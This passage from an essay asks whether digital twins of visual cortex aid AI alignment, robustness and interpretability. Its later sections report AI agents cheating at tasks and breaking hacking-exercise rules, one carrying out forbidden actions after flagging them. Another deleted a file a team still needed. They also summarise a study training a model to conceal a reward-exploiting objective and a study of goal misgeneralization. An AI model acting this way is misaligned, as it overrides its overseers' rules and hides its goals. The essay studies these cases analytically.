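But this was transfer to new animals, not to new brain areas. The core had learned from six visual areas, including the four the team later used to compare the twin's tuning with that of new mice. In a separate comparison, models trained on individual mice were about as accurate for three higher visual areas as for V1. That suggests one architecture suits several visual areas, but the training data included neurons from all of them. A harder test would be to train a core on V1 alone, then freeze it and fit readouts to a higher area.

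The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes a wider range of models that learn from recordings and then predict new neural activity or movement. According to the article, these models can partly generalize across animals, related brain areas and similar tasks. Neurons seem to work in collective patterns that different animals share, and this also happens in frontal cortex. For example, when monkeys compare two stimuli shown in sequence, patterns across the recorded population of prefrontal neurons represent what each stimulus was and when it appeared.

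This makes it plausible that a core trained on frontal cortex would transfer to the frontal cortex of new animals, which is different from a visual core transferring to frontal cortex. The article adds that most results so far cover one region across similar tasks, or several related regions during the same task. Even within a region, neuroscientists can't predict which tasks will produce similar patterns.

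Researchers have already built twins outside cortex. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* reports a twin that also has a convolutional core and learns from natural films. It predicts signals in the fibers that arrive from the eye, so it models the input to the superior colliculus, not how the superior colliculus processes that input. The researchers still had to record in the new region and train a model for it.

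Mineault and colleagues expect that higher areas will need more elaborate cores, partly because an animal's internal state affects those areas more. They suggest using a lower area's core as the starting point for training a higher area's core. This seems sensible, since a frontal neuron that responds to a picture of food depends on earlier areas to recognize the picture.

Keeping the visual core frozen would be much riskier. If its features could explain only 20 percent of the reliable variation in a frontal neuron's activity, FEVE could never exceed 0.2 under the roadmap's formula.

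### Why uniformity may support the objection

Byrnes thinks uniformity supports the opposite of what a defender of twins wants to conclude. Adult cortex handles vision, movement, language and planning. If all its areas run much the same algorithm, the algorithm can't explain why they do such different things. Byrnes thinks the differences arise because each area learns its job from its inputs and training signals. Engineers similarly train one type of network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot.

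A general learner of this kind doesn't contain the goals it is taught. Suppose the two animals from the earlier example, one that approaches food and one that approaches predators, start with identical wiring, all weights at zero, and the learning rule from Byrnes's Thought Assessors. If the teaching signal is 8 for food and −8 for the predator, small adjustments eventually bring the weights to (1, −1), and the animal seeks food. If the signals are reversed, the weights settle at (−1, 1), and it seeks predators. The difference in their behavior comes entirely from the teaching signal, which the steering subsystem supplies in Byrnes's theory.

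In Asterisk, Marblestone names three ingredients of modern AI, which are architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". Cortical areas are most likely to share architectures and learning rules, so if he is right, what they share is what AI developers least need to learn from the brain. In 2016 he also proposed that evolution gave different parts of the cortex different training objectives. In that case, visual and frontal areas would have different objectives even if they shared a learning rule.

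Success could even be harmful, if Byrnes is right to fear that people will work out too soon how the cortex learns. He writes that the details of the brain's learning algorithms are very helpful for making AI powerful but "minimally helpful for making it safe". He would probably regret a twin that revealed a learning rule common to the whole cortex, even though it would be a major advance for neuroscience.

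The weakest step in his argument is the inference that a uniform cortex must learn everything from scratch. He says he can't see how else to make sense of uniformity, but other researchers think they can. Some compare the cortex to a network that evolution has already partly trained, so that areas with similar circuits begin life with different useful connections. Many evolutionary psychologists also believe the cortex contains innate specialized modules.

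If they are right and frontal cortex has some built-in preferences specific to it, a twin of visual cortex would miss those too. A defender of twins therefore gains little by giving up Byrnes's version of uniformity. A shared format is a more promising option, in which areas learn different things but represent them in similar ways. Methods for reading a visual twin might then work on a frontal one. Researchers would still need frontal recordings, and they would have to measure behavior to find out which outcomes the preferences favored.

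### An experiment that could settle it

The picture-and-food task described earlier could test these ideas because it varies both the mouse's hunger and which picture brings food. The experimenters record throughout from visual cortex and from orbitofrontal cortex, where neurons track value.

They then train two cores of the same design on the same mice. Both receive the video, pupil size, running speed, hunger and a record of recent rewards. One learns to predict the visual neurons and the other the orbitofrontal neurons. A third core keeps its random starting weights. The experimenters freeze all three, attach simple linear readouts, and test how well each predicts orbitofrontal neurons in new mice. A transfer score is

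T = (F_visual − F_random) / (F_frontal − F_random)

where each F is the FEVE that a core achieves. If the random core scores 0.1, the frontal core 0.5 and the visual core 0.2, then T is 0.25, so the visual core provides a quarter of the benefit of training on the right area. The random core matters because even untrained features can predict neurons to some extent.

The experimenters should calculate T once for differences between pictures and again for how the response to one picture changes with hunger or the rule. They also have to estimate noise separately for each condition, or they will count the effects of hunger as noise.

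Researchers could also test whether the learning rule carries over. They would infer a rule from how visual neurons change during training, apply it to a simulated frontal area, and see whether it predicts how real orbitofrontal neurons change after the reversal. They would run the simulation both with a measured reward signal, such as dopamine neuron activity, and without any information about reward.

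| Test | Prediction if visual findings reveal goals | Prediction if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Visual core, differences between pictures | High T | T could also be high |
| Visual core, changes with hunger or the rule | High T | T near 0 |
| Visual learning rule, with the reward signal | Predicts the changes | May also predict them |
| Visual learning rule, without the reward signal | Predicts which picture gains value | Can't tell which picture gains value |

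The answer depends on the second and fourth rows. If only the other two came out well, cortex would be fairly uniform and Byrnes would still be right about where goals come from. A high T in the second row would seriously weaken the objection, because it would mean that visual cortex combines sights with needs much as orbitofrontal cortex does. The hunger experiments by Burgess and colleagues suggest that V1 would fail this test and that postrhinal cortex would be more likely to pass.

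A failure in mice wouldn't settle the question for primates. A mouse's orbitofrontal cortex lacks a proper fourth layer, so a visual core might transfer badly for that reason alone. Repeating the test in macaque frontal areas with and without this layer would show how much the difference in wiring matters.

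## Check what robustness and interpretability add to safety

A defender of sensory twins can concede that they contain nothing about goals and still argue for funding them, because bad goals are only one of the reasons AI systems cause harm. A self-driving car with the right goals can still hit a child that its cameras miss. Mineault and colleagues describe a child running into the street in a snowstorm while a traffic light malfunctions, a combination so rare that developers can't expect to find it in their training data.

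This second reply is that twins could make artificial vision more robust and could help researchers develop better interpretability methods. These two claims rest on different evidence, and only one conflicts with the objection.

### How a faint pattern fools a classifier

The roadmap's chihuahua that became a microwave is an adversarial image, one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. A very simple classifier shows how this can happen. It computes

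score = w · x

where x is the list of brightness values in a picture, each between 0 and 1, and w is a list of weights. A positive score means "chihuahua" and a negative one means "microwave". A color photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has about 150,000 brightness values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the photograph scores 1.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower each brightness value by 0.001 where the weight is positive and raise it by 0.001 where the weight is negative, which nobody could see. Each change lowers the score by 0.00001, but 150,000 of them lower it by 1.5, so the score drops to −0.5 and the network labels the chihuahua a microwave. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.004. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still have no defense against an attack.

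Real networks aren't this simple, but they have a similar weakness. Mineault and colleagues describe one explanation, in which networks can learn both robust and non-robust features. Both predict the right label on ordinary pictures, but non-robust features stop working after small changes to the picture. There are many more non-robust features, so a network trained only for accuracy ends up relying on them. People seem to rely on robust features, perhaps because evolution has had a long time to select for vision that works in the real world.

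The best defense so far is adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights θ to minimize the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x is a picture, y is its correct label and L is the network's error. At each step the training procedure searches for the small change that does the most damage, and then adjusts the network to withstand it. This is expensive. According to the roadmap, the most robust networks for CIFAR, a collection of tiny pictures, took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. To reach human robustness on full-size photographs, developers might need many times the computing power behind GPT-4. If recordings from brains offered a shortcut, it would be worth a lot.

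### What neural data have added

The roadmap lists four studies that used neural recordings to train image classifiers. These classifiers were 9.0 to 37.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary networks on attacked or degraded pictures.

| Recordings | How the network used them | What the test pictures contained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Matched similarities between responses | Random noise | 12.9 to 22.5 |
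| 188 neurons in macaque IT | Matched similarities between responses | Deliberate attacks | 9.6 to 20.9 |
| 102 neurons in macaque V1 | Began with a stage modeled on V1 | Strong deliberate attacks | 18.1 to 37.1 |
| 458 neurons in macaque V1 | Learned to predict responses as a second task | Distortions | 9.0 |

These are impressive gains from so few neurons, but only two of the studies tested deliberate attacks. The largest gains came from building known properties of V1 into the first stage of a network, which doesn't require a twin. Mineault and colleagues also point out that most of these studies compared their networks with undefended ones. A network that scores 37 points higher than an undefended one could still be well behind an adversarially trained one.

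To make the fairer comparison, they ran a simulation in which a small artificial network stood in for the brain. They first made this "teacher" robust through adversarial training, using a toy dataset called MNIST-1D, which a computer can generate in any quantity. Then they trained student networks. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels, while others also had to match the teacher's internal activity. In outline, the second group minimized

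label error + λ · Σ(R_student − R_teacher)²

where R is a table of how similarly a network responds to each pair of inputs, λ sets how much the matching counts, and the sum runs over all pairs and three layers. The matching used only clean examples, with no attacks.

With the least training data, students that learned only from labels were 45 percent accurate under attack, while students that also matched the teacher's activity were 62 percent accurate. So the teacher passed on a good deal of its robustness through responses to ordinary inputs, the only kind most twins learn from. But adversarial training alone reached 68 percent, and adding activity matching raised that by at most one percentage point. By the roadmap's estimate, developers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computing power. Avoiding that increase would be a meaningful saving for a very large network, but it's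 a much smaller benefit than the table of gains suggests.

A real brain would also make a worse teacher than the simulated one, because its responses are noisy and researchers can record only a limited number of them. When Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

Twins could help with this. If a neuron responds to the same picture with 4, 9 and 5, a good twin predicts something near the average of 6, so the student can learn from a clean signal. But the twin also adds its own errors, and repeating the picture more times doesn't remove them. It might even share the weakness it is meant to fix, since it is usually a conventional network that wasn't trained on adversarial pictures. If a faint pattern changed the twin's predictions but not the responses of the animal's neurons, a student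 would learn the twin's mistake. The roadmap therefore recommends recording how neurons respond to adversarial pictures, and calls the lack of such measurements a bottleneck.

Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to robust AI. They put more hope in an indirect path, in which neuroscientists work out how brains form robust representations and engineers design new algorithms based on the same principles. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had simply trained a large network to imitate neural data and then attacked it.

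That was in 2024. In later work by Gokce and colleagues, a network lost 1.4 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures after extra training on neural data, which suggests a further drawback. A proposal written now should therefore report accuracy on ordinary pictures as well as attacked ones, and compare its network with the best current defense, using the same amount of compute for both.

### Current models still make mistakes about what they see

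Better vision would be useful even without attackers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

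The 73 percent is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and it depends on the team's choice of questions. The team built each question family from a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. Still, the figure is good evidence that perception remains a weak point in otherwise very capable systems.

It's less clear that a twin of V1 or V4 would fix it. To count the mugs without steam, a model has to recognize shapes and textures, as those areas do, but it also has to decide which mugs are at the front, check each one and keep track of the total. The errors could arise at any of these stages, and if they arise late, better early features won't help. Someone could test this fairly easily by training one model to match a twin, giving another the same amount of extra training on ordinary pictures, and comparing their scores on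 the visual questions.

### Seeing the coin and running past it

An AI system that sees well can still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a video game called CoinRun. An agent crosses a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

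Suppose R_coin is the reward an agent would get for touching the coin and R_end the reward it would get for reaching the end. In every training level the two events happen together, so

R_coin = R_end

and the rewards give the agent no reason to learn one goal over the other. Sharper vision wouldn't have changed this, because the coin was already in plain view. What did help was moving the coin in a small share of the training levels, which made the two rewards differ.

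Another experiment in the same paper is more favorable to twins. An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, so it had apparently learned to pursue color rather than shape. The way a system represents what it sees can influence which goal it acquires. People tend to identify objects by shape, so an agent with more humanlike vision might have chosen the line. But if the designer had cared about yellow things, that choice would have been wrong. Copying human vision could usefully make an agent's mistakes more predictable to people, but it would not give the agent its designer's goals.

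The agents in these experiments were small and learned from scratch. Today's AI agents understand instructions far better, but they still sometimes get the reward without doing what people intended. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough; the one for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

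A cheating rate doesn't directly measure goals. Faisal reports a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have put its own task ahead of the other team's work, or it may have failed to notice that anyone needed the file, which would be closer to a mistake of perception.

Evidence from Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to explain that way. The institute gave leading models hacking exercises with explicit rules and counted any action that broke the rules or exceeded the permitted scope as cheating. It searched the records for such actions with another AI model, which probably missed some, so it treats its counts as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and, when asked about it later, called it wrong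 less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models had read and understood the rules, so better perception would not have stopped them.

A robust model can also behave worse than other models. Gray Swan tests how well agents resist indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this test, although they cheat more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only one comparison, and it concerns hidden instructions rather than altered pictures, but it suggests that a developer can make a system hard to mislead without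 making it follow the rules.

Better vision would also make a system with bad goals more effective. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing AI capabilities, but robust vision is partly an increase in capabilities. This concern matters more for a general-purpose agent than for a driverless car, where most of the danger comes from accidents.

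### A network with an animal to check it against

Interpretability is more closely related to goals. If developers could reliably work out what a network is computing, they might find a bad goal before the system acted on it. A twin is a convenient network to practice on because researchers can inspect every weight, switch off any part and run as many experiments as they like. They can also check in the animal whether what they found is true of the brain.

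One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cars and cats. Many researchers took neurons like this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, discusses this neuron in an October 2026 post. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cars and cats share.

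Suppose a twin contained a unit like that, with a response of 8 to cars and 8 to cats, and one recorded neuron whose predicted activity depended almost entirely on it. If the unit detects a V, a bare V on a blank background should also produce a response near 8. If it combines separate detectors for cars and cats, the bare V should produce almost nothing. Researchers would first try this in the twin and then show the same V to the animal:

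- If the twin and the neuron both respond at 8, the V explanation holds for both.
- If the twin responds at 8 and the neuron at 0, the researchers understood the twin correctly, but the twin is wrong about the brain.
- If the twin responds at 0, the V explanation of the twin was wrong.

Only the first two outcomes require an animal. Researchers can discover that they have misread a network, whether a twin or a language model, by experimenting on the network itself. Experiments on the animal mainly test whether the twin is a good model of the brain. That matters a great deal to a neuroscientist but less to someone who wants to know what a language model is doing, since the language model isn't supposed to be a model of anything else.

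Comparison with the animal's neurons does offer some protection against a subtler mistake. An interpretability method might pick out patterns peculiar to one network and give them plausible names. If its findings repeatedly hold for living neurons too, the method is probably detecting something real about how visual systems work. Mineault and colleagues note that neuroscientists have already used digital twins to map which changes to a picture leave a neuron's response the same, and to study how a neuron's preferences shift with the state of the brain.

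Others would instead use AI models to study the brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that neuroscientists should perturb these models somewhat as biologists perturb laboratory animals, although nobody built the models to explain the brain. This is a good plan for neuroscience, but for AI safety, the methods researchers refine along the way would matter more than what they learn about the brain.

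### Would the same methods find a goal?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether lessons from vision networks apply even to language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Cammarata now considers most neurons readable, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites two other skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford dismissed the post as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Nobody can measure such a percentage, so Hilton's number is best read as an expression of strong doubt. Cammarata extends the lessons from vision to language, but a defender of twins must also extend them from features to goals.

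Goals are harder to find than features because no single input reveals them. You can test whether a unit detects a V by showing it a V. But a language model may represent both what its user wants and what its graders reward, and both representations may be active in every conversation. Even a method that found both perfectly could miss which one the model is pursuing, because that becomes clear only when the two conflict.

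In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether researchers could find a language model's hidden objective. They gave the model the objective of writing whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training. They first trained it on invented documents about these networks' supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited quirks left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

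Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. The methods that worked included searching the training data, provoking behavior that revealed the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

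Sparse autoencoders are good evidence for the defenders of twins. The idea behind them draws heavily on the work of Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who argued in 1996 that V1 represents natural scenes with only a few active neurons at a time. So a theory of visual cortex contributed, decades later, to a tool that helps find hidden goals. Because nobody could have predicted this in 1996, it is a reason to fund vision research in general but a weak reason to expect a similar contribution from any particular twin.

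The experiment also shows that a good test of goal-finding needs a model whose goal is already known. Marks and colleagues knew the goal because they had planted it. A twin of V1 contains no goal, so a researcher who searched it for one and found nothing would learn very little about the method. The audited model learned its goal from documents that spell it out, which may have made the goal easier to find than one that emerged gradually in training. But the audit did test the ability to find goals, which no existing study of visual features does.

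### Prediction and understanding

The case for using twins as a training ground for interpretability also assumes that people can understand the twins, which neuroscientists are debating. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in large networks that learn to predict brain activity, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink all released or began building such models this year. In November, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's lead author, debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict the brain will also help explain it, and discussed whether an explanation would have to include the body.

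Few people dispute that predictions of brain responses have improved. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes Meta's TRIBE v2, which learned from more than 1,000 hours of brain scans of 720 people. It predicts responses to new films, sounds and texts several times as accurately as older linear models.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubts that this is enough. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), she says that we now understand neither the brain nor the model, and that you can't "explain one black box with another black box". She has a point, but researchers can look inside the model and rerun it as often as they like, which they can't do with a brain. This makes a twin easier to study, although researchers still have to explain how it works.

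Two systems can also make the same predictions by different means. Suppose a neuron responds equally to light edges and dark edges. Write x for the contrast of the edge, positive for light and negative for dark. The brain might add together two inputs, one for each kind of edge, while the twin squares a single signal and takes the root:

brain: r = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

twin: r = √(x²)

Both equal the size of x, so the twin predicts the neuron perfectly for every edge. If an experimenter silences the brain's input for light edges, the neuron stops responding to light edges but still responds to dark ones. The twin has no separate input for light edges, and weakening its one signal reduces both responses. Someone who studied only the twin would therefore get the brain wrong, even with a correct understanding of the twin. Researchers have to interfere with real neurons to detect the difference.

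The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives a good example of what an explanation can do that a prediction can't. In drift-diffusion models, a decision builds up as evidence accumulates, roughly as

x(t) = d · t + noise

until x reaches a threshold, where d is the strength of the evidence. Psychologists devised these models to explain how quickly and accurately people make choices. The same models later turned out to describe neurons in the parietal cortex, whose activity ramps up before a decision. The article argues that a network that has merely memorized which outputs go with which inputs could never make such a leap from one field to another.

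This debate matters less when a twin is used only to train a student network, which can become more robust by copying the twin's responses even if nobody understands either network. Mineault and colleagues consider this direct path narrow. The debate matters more for the path they find more hopeful and for any attempt to learn about the brain from the inside of a twin, because both depend on finding out how the brain achieves its robustness.

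Whether a brain model needs to include the body matters for motivation too, since a digital twin of visual cortex usually has no input for hunger or thirst. If explaining vision takes a model of the body, as readers of Brunton and Mineault may conclude, explaining what an animal wants surely does too.

### Which part of the reply rebuts the objection

Better robustness wouldn't answer the objection, which is about alignment. All four of its steps could still be true even if a twin halved the number of accidents. Robustness may still be a good reason to fund a twin, but funders should then compare the proposal with adversarial training, better cameras and more varied training data, and they shouldn't treat it as more urgent because AI systems might have dangerous goals. The maze experiment is a partial exception, since it suggests that visual representations can influence which goals a system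 learns. Researchers would need to show this with a twin before it was strong evidence that twins help with alignment.

The interpretability claim does challenge the objection, which concludes that a twin reveals little about how goals form and does little for alignment. Even if all three premises and the first part of the conclusion are true, the second part could be false, because a twin might help researchers develop methods that later expose a hidden goal in an AI system. There is little evidence for this so far. The audit by Marks and colleagues succeeded without a twin, and researchers can test interpretability methods on goals by planting one in a language model, which costs much less than recording from thousands of neurons.

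A defender of twins could strengthen the claim by running a similar audit. They would record from postrhinal cortex in hungry and fed mice, where hunger is known to change responses to food cues, and train a model to infer the animal's state from recent neural activity. Several teams, not told about hunger or the feeding schedule, would then look for whatever internal variable changes the responses to food pictures, say what they think it is, and predict what would happen if someone fed the mouse. The experimenters could test those predictions by feeding the mouse. Hunger is a need and not yet a goal, so success would show only that the methods can find one ingredient of motivation. But the teams would be looking for an ingredient that nobody planted, and their predictions would be checked in a living animal, neither of which the language-model audits can offer.

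## Check whether sensory work must come first

A defender of twins can accept that today's models reveal almost nothing about goals and still present them as the first stage of a longer program, in which researchers model the senses now and motivation later. This could mean that nobody could understand motivation without sensory models, that sensory models might make later work faster or cheaper, or that sensory cortex might just be the easiest place to begin. Readers can come away from a good argument that sensory cortex is easiest believing that sensory models are necessary, but only necessity would justify delaying research on motivation.

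Mineault and colleagues call sensory models a stepping stone, but they don't claim that sensory work must come first. None of the methods they suggest for inferring the brain's reward function starts from a finished digital twin.

### How a finch learns what to aim for

The argument that sensory work must come first starts from the fact that a brain can't value what it can't represent, just as the two-neuron animal could have no values v without responses s. If values depend on representations, it seems natural to work out the representations first.

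Birdsong is the best example, because a young finch learns to value a song that his genes don't specify. A male zebra finch memorizes the song of an adult tutor, often his father, between about 20 and 40 days of age. He then practices until about day 90, when his song settles into a copy. Gadagkar points out in *Dopamine for performance evaluation* that finches don't practice for food or juice. The bird has to compare his own singing with the song he remembers, and his brain has to treat a good match as a success.

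Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether dopamine neurons take part. They recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons, in 26 singing finches. A little under half the time that a bird sang a chosen syllable, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over it, so that the bird seemed to have sung it wrong. In 17 of the neurons, firing fell by an average of 75 percent after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, the same neurons fired 77 percent more than usual at the moment the distortion would have come. The team found that 14 of the 125 neurons connect to Area X, a region that finches need for learning songs, and 13 of those 14 signaled errors.

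This looks like a reward prediction error, with the quality of the song in place of food. Score a clean syllable as 1 and a distorted one as 0. If the computer distorts a fraction p of renditions, the bird should expect an average of 1 − p, so

error after a clean syllable = 1 − (1 − p) = p

Ten of the birds sang with one syllable distorted 49 percent of the time and another distorted 20 percent of the time. For clean renditions, the formula gives errors of 0.49 and 0.20, and firing rose by 67 and 22 percent. The formula fits distorted renditions less well. It gives errors of −0.51 and −0.80, but firing fell by about the same amount for both syllables. Dopamine neurons show similarly weak scaling when food or juice is worse than expected.

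*A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) examines where this signal might come from. An area called AIV receives input from the finch's equivalent of auditory cortex and sends fibers to the dopamine neurons. The team damaged AIV in young finches that had heard their tutors but hadn't yet begun to copy them. Eight birds lost more than half of AIV and, on average, 87 percent of their ability to imitate. Their adult songs were about as unlike their tutors' as the songs of unrelated birds are unlike each other. Deafness alone doesn't explain this, because deafening slightly older birds typically ruined their songs within a week, while damaging AIV at that age had no such effect in two weeks.

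So sound-processing areas that have learned the tutor's song help produce a reward signal. This is a good reason to model sensory areas, because someone who studied only the hypothalamus would never find out which song a particular finch was trying to sing.

A typical twin would miss the signal, however. Of 17 AIV neurons that project to the dopamine regions, 7 responded to bursts of noise while the bird sang. None of 53 such neurons responded when birds heard recordings of their own songs with noise bursts added. The dopamine neurons in the experiment by Gadagkar and colleagues also stopped distinguishing distorted from clean syllables during playback. A twin trained on a bird that is only listening could predict its neurons perfectly and still lack the error signal.

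### A sensory model that produces a reward

A model of a sensory area can do better if it includes learning and the bird's own actions. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, simulated an auditory circuit that receives both sound and a signal from the areas that control singing, which marks the current moment in the song. While the simulated bird memorizes its tutor, the circuit learns to use that timing signal to cancel the tutor's song. In outline, its output is

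e(t) = s(t) − c(t)

where s(t) is the response to the sound at time t and c(t) is the response that the circuit has learned to cancel at that moment. Suppose the tutor's note drives two neurons at (8, 2). A perfect copy leaves (0, 0) after cancellation. A note that drives them at (5, 6) leaves (−3, 4), which is an error of size 5.

Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from finches. The version that learned by changing connections to and from inhibitory neurons matched best. They then used the model's error signal to train a simple artificial learner, which learned to copy the sound patterns of an adult finch's song. This is the best evidence for the reply that sensory work must come first, because a model of a sensory area produced a signal that could train behavior.

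But the size of an error doesn't determine whether the bird should avoid it. In their simulation, the researchers chose to make the learner reduce its errors. In a finch, the connection from AIV to the dopamine neurons seems to be what makes the bird reduce them. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers activated that connection whenever adult birds sang a syllable at certain pitches, and the birds learned to avoid those pitches.

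Other circuits can assign the same sound a different value. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15 percent of the VTA's dopamine neurons project to the song system, and that these neurons signal song errors. Many of the others became more active when the bird heard noise, which may explain why noise can attract a finch to a place even though it acts as an error in his song. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that company also matters, because the circuits that correct a male during solitary practice suppress their error signals when he sings to a mate.

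Even in birdsong, where the bird needs his auditory areas to judge his song, researchers could study the reward without first building a model of those areas. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X while six young finches learned 25 syllables, with no artificial distortion. They described each rendition with 124 acoustic features from standard audio software, and scored it by whether it was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than his previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best renditions of 24 syllables and fell after the worst renditions of all 25. It also predicted how the song would change over the next few hundred renditions.

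A brain has to represent a song before it can value it, but that doesn't mean scientists have to study sensory representation before they study value.

### Reward research did not wait for vision

The history of reward research also suggests that sensory work need not come first. Gadagkar describes how James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 that a rat will press a lever to stimulate its own brain, with no food involved. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues described reward prediction errors in the dopamine neurons of monkeys that had learned to expect juice one second after a light. The experimenters had to know that the monkeys could see the light, but not how their visual cortex processed it.

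Neuroscientists developed the theory of reward prediction error without a good model of V1, which they still don't have. Mineault and colleagues recall a famous later estimate by Olshausen and Field that neuroscientists still didn't know what 85 percent of V1 was doing.

Hunger research is a similar case. Researchers understand the pathways that make food rewarding fairly well, and the roadmap notes that these are a prime target for obesity treatments. It describes affection, parental care and other social rewards as poorly understood. Byrnes attributes the wealth of data on hunger circuits in the hypothalamus to their medical importance. So progress seems to have depended more on whether someone had a reason to fund the work than on how advanced vision science was.

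A defender of twins could answer that lights, juice and hunger are easy cases. Experimenters can't switch on the contempt of an admired colleague the way they switch on a light, and a theory of shame will need to explain how the brain represents other people. I think this is right, but it supports modeling the areas that represent people and social situations, and doesn't give V1 or V4 priority. Researchers may also find substitutes for a brain model, as Kasdin's team did with audio software.

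Dependence can also run the other way, with simple innate signals shaping what the senses learn. Asterisk describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) of how infants might learn to recognize hands and follow a gaze:

1. A simple innate detector notices when one thing makes another move, and the system labels the mover as a "hand".
2. An innate face detector draws attention to the eyes.
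3. By assuming that eyes tend to look toward hands, the system learns to work out where somebody is looking.

Following a gaze then helps a child attend to the same things as a parent, which supports imitation and an understanding of other minds. If infants do learn this way, a complete model of an adult's visual cortex would show that it represents hands and gaze, but you would have to study the innate detectors to explain why it learned to. The model of infant learning only demonstrates that such learning is possible, though. It shows that learned vision may depend on simpler innate signals, but those signals are visual cues rather than motives, so it doesn't show that motivation has to come first.

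### How much a head start would save

It is more plausible that sensory models could help than that they must come first. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a core from a lower area might give a higher area's model a good start. This would reduce the data needed to fit the core, which is the part of a twin that takes the most data. In their fit to mouse V1, the slope that measures improvement with more data was 1.13 for the readouts and only 0.15 for the core.

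The potential savings grow at higher stages. The roadmap projects that reaching an FEVE of 80 percent would take 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4. A session with current electrodes lasts at most 3 to 4 hours, so the macaque V1 recording would barely fit into one session. Mouse V1 would take at least two sessions and macaque V4 at least seven, unless implants could record from the same cells for days.

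An area that tracks value would probably need more hours, because its responses also depend on the animal's state. Suppose it needs 26 hours in each of four conditions, where the animal is hungry or fed and either picture A or picture B brings food. That's 104 hours. If a model could learn how the area responds to pictures once, in 26 hours, and then needed only 5 more hours for each condition, the total would be 46. I made up the 5-hour figure, and nobody has shown that a visual core would save this much, but a saving like this would help research on motivation.

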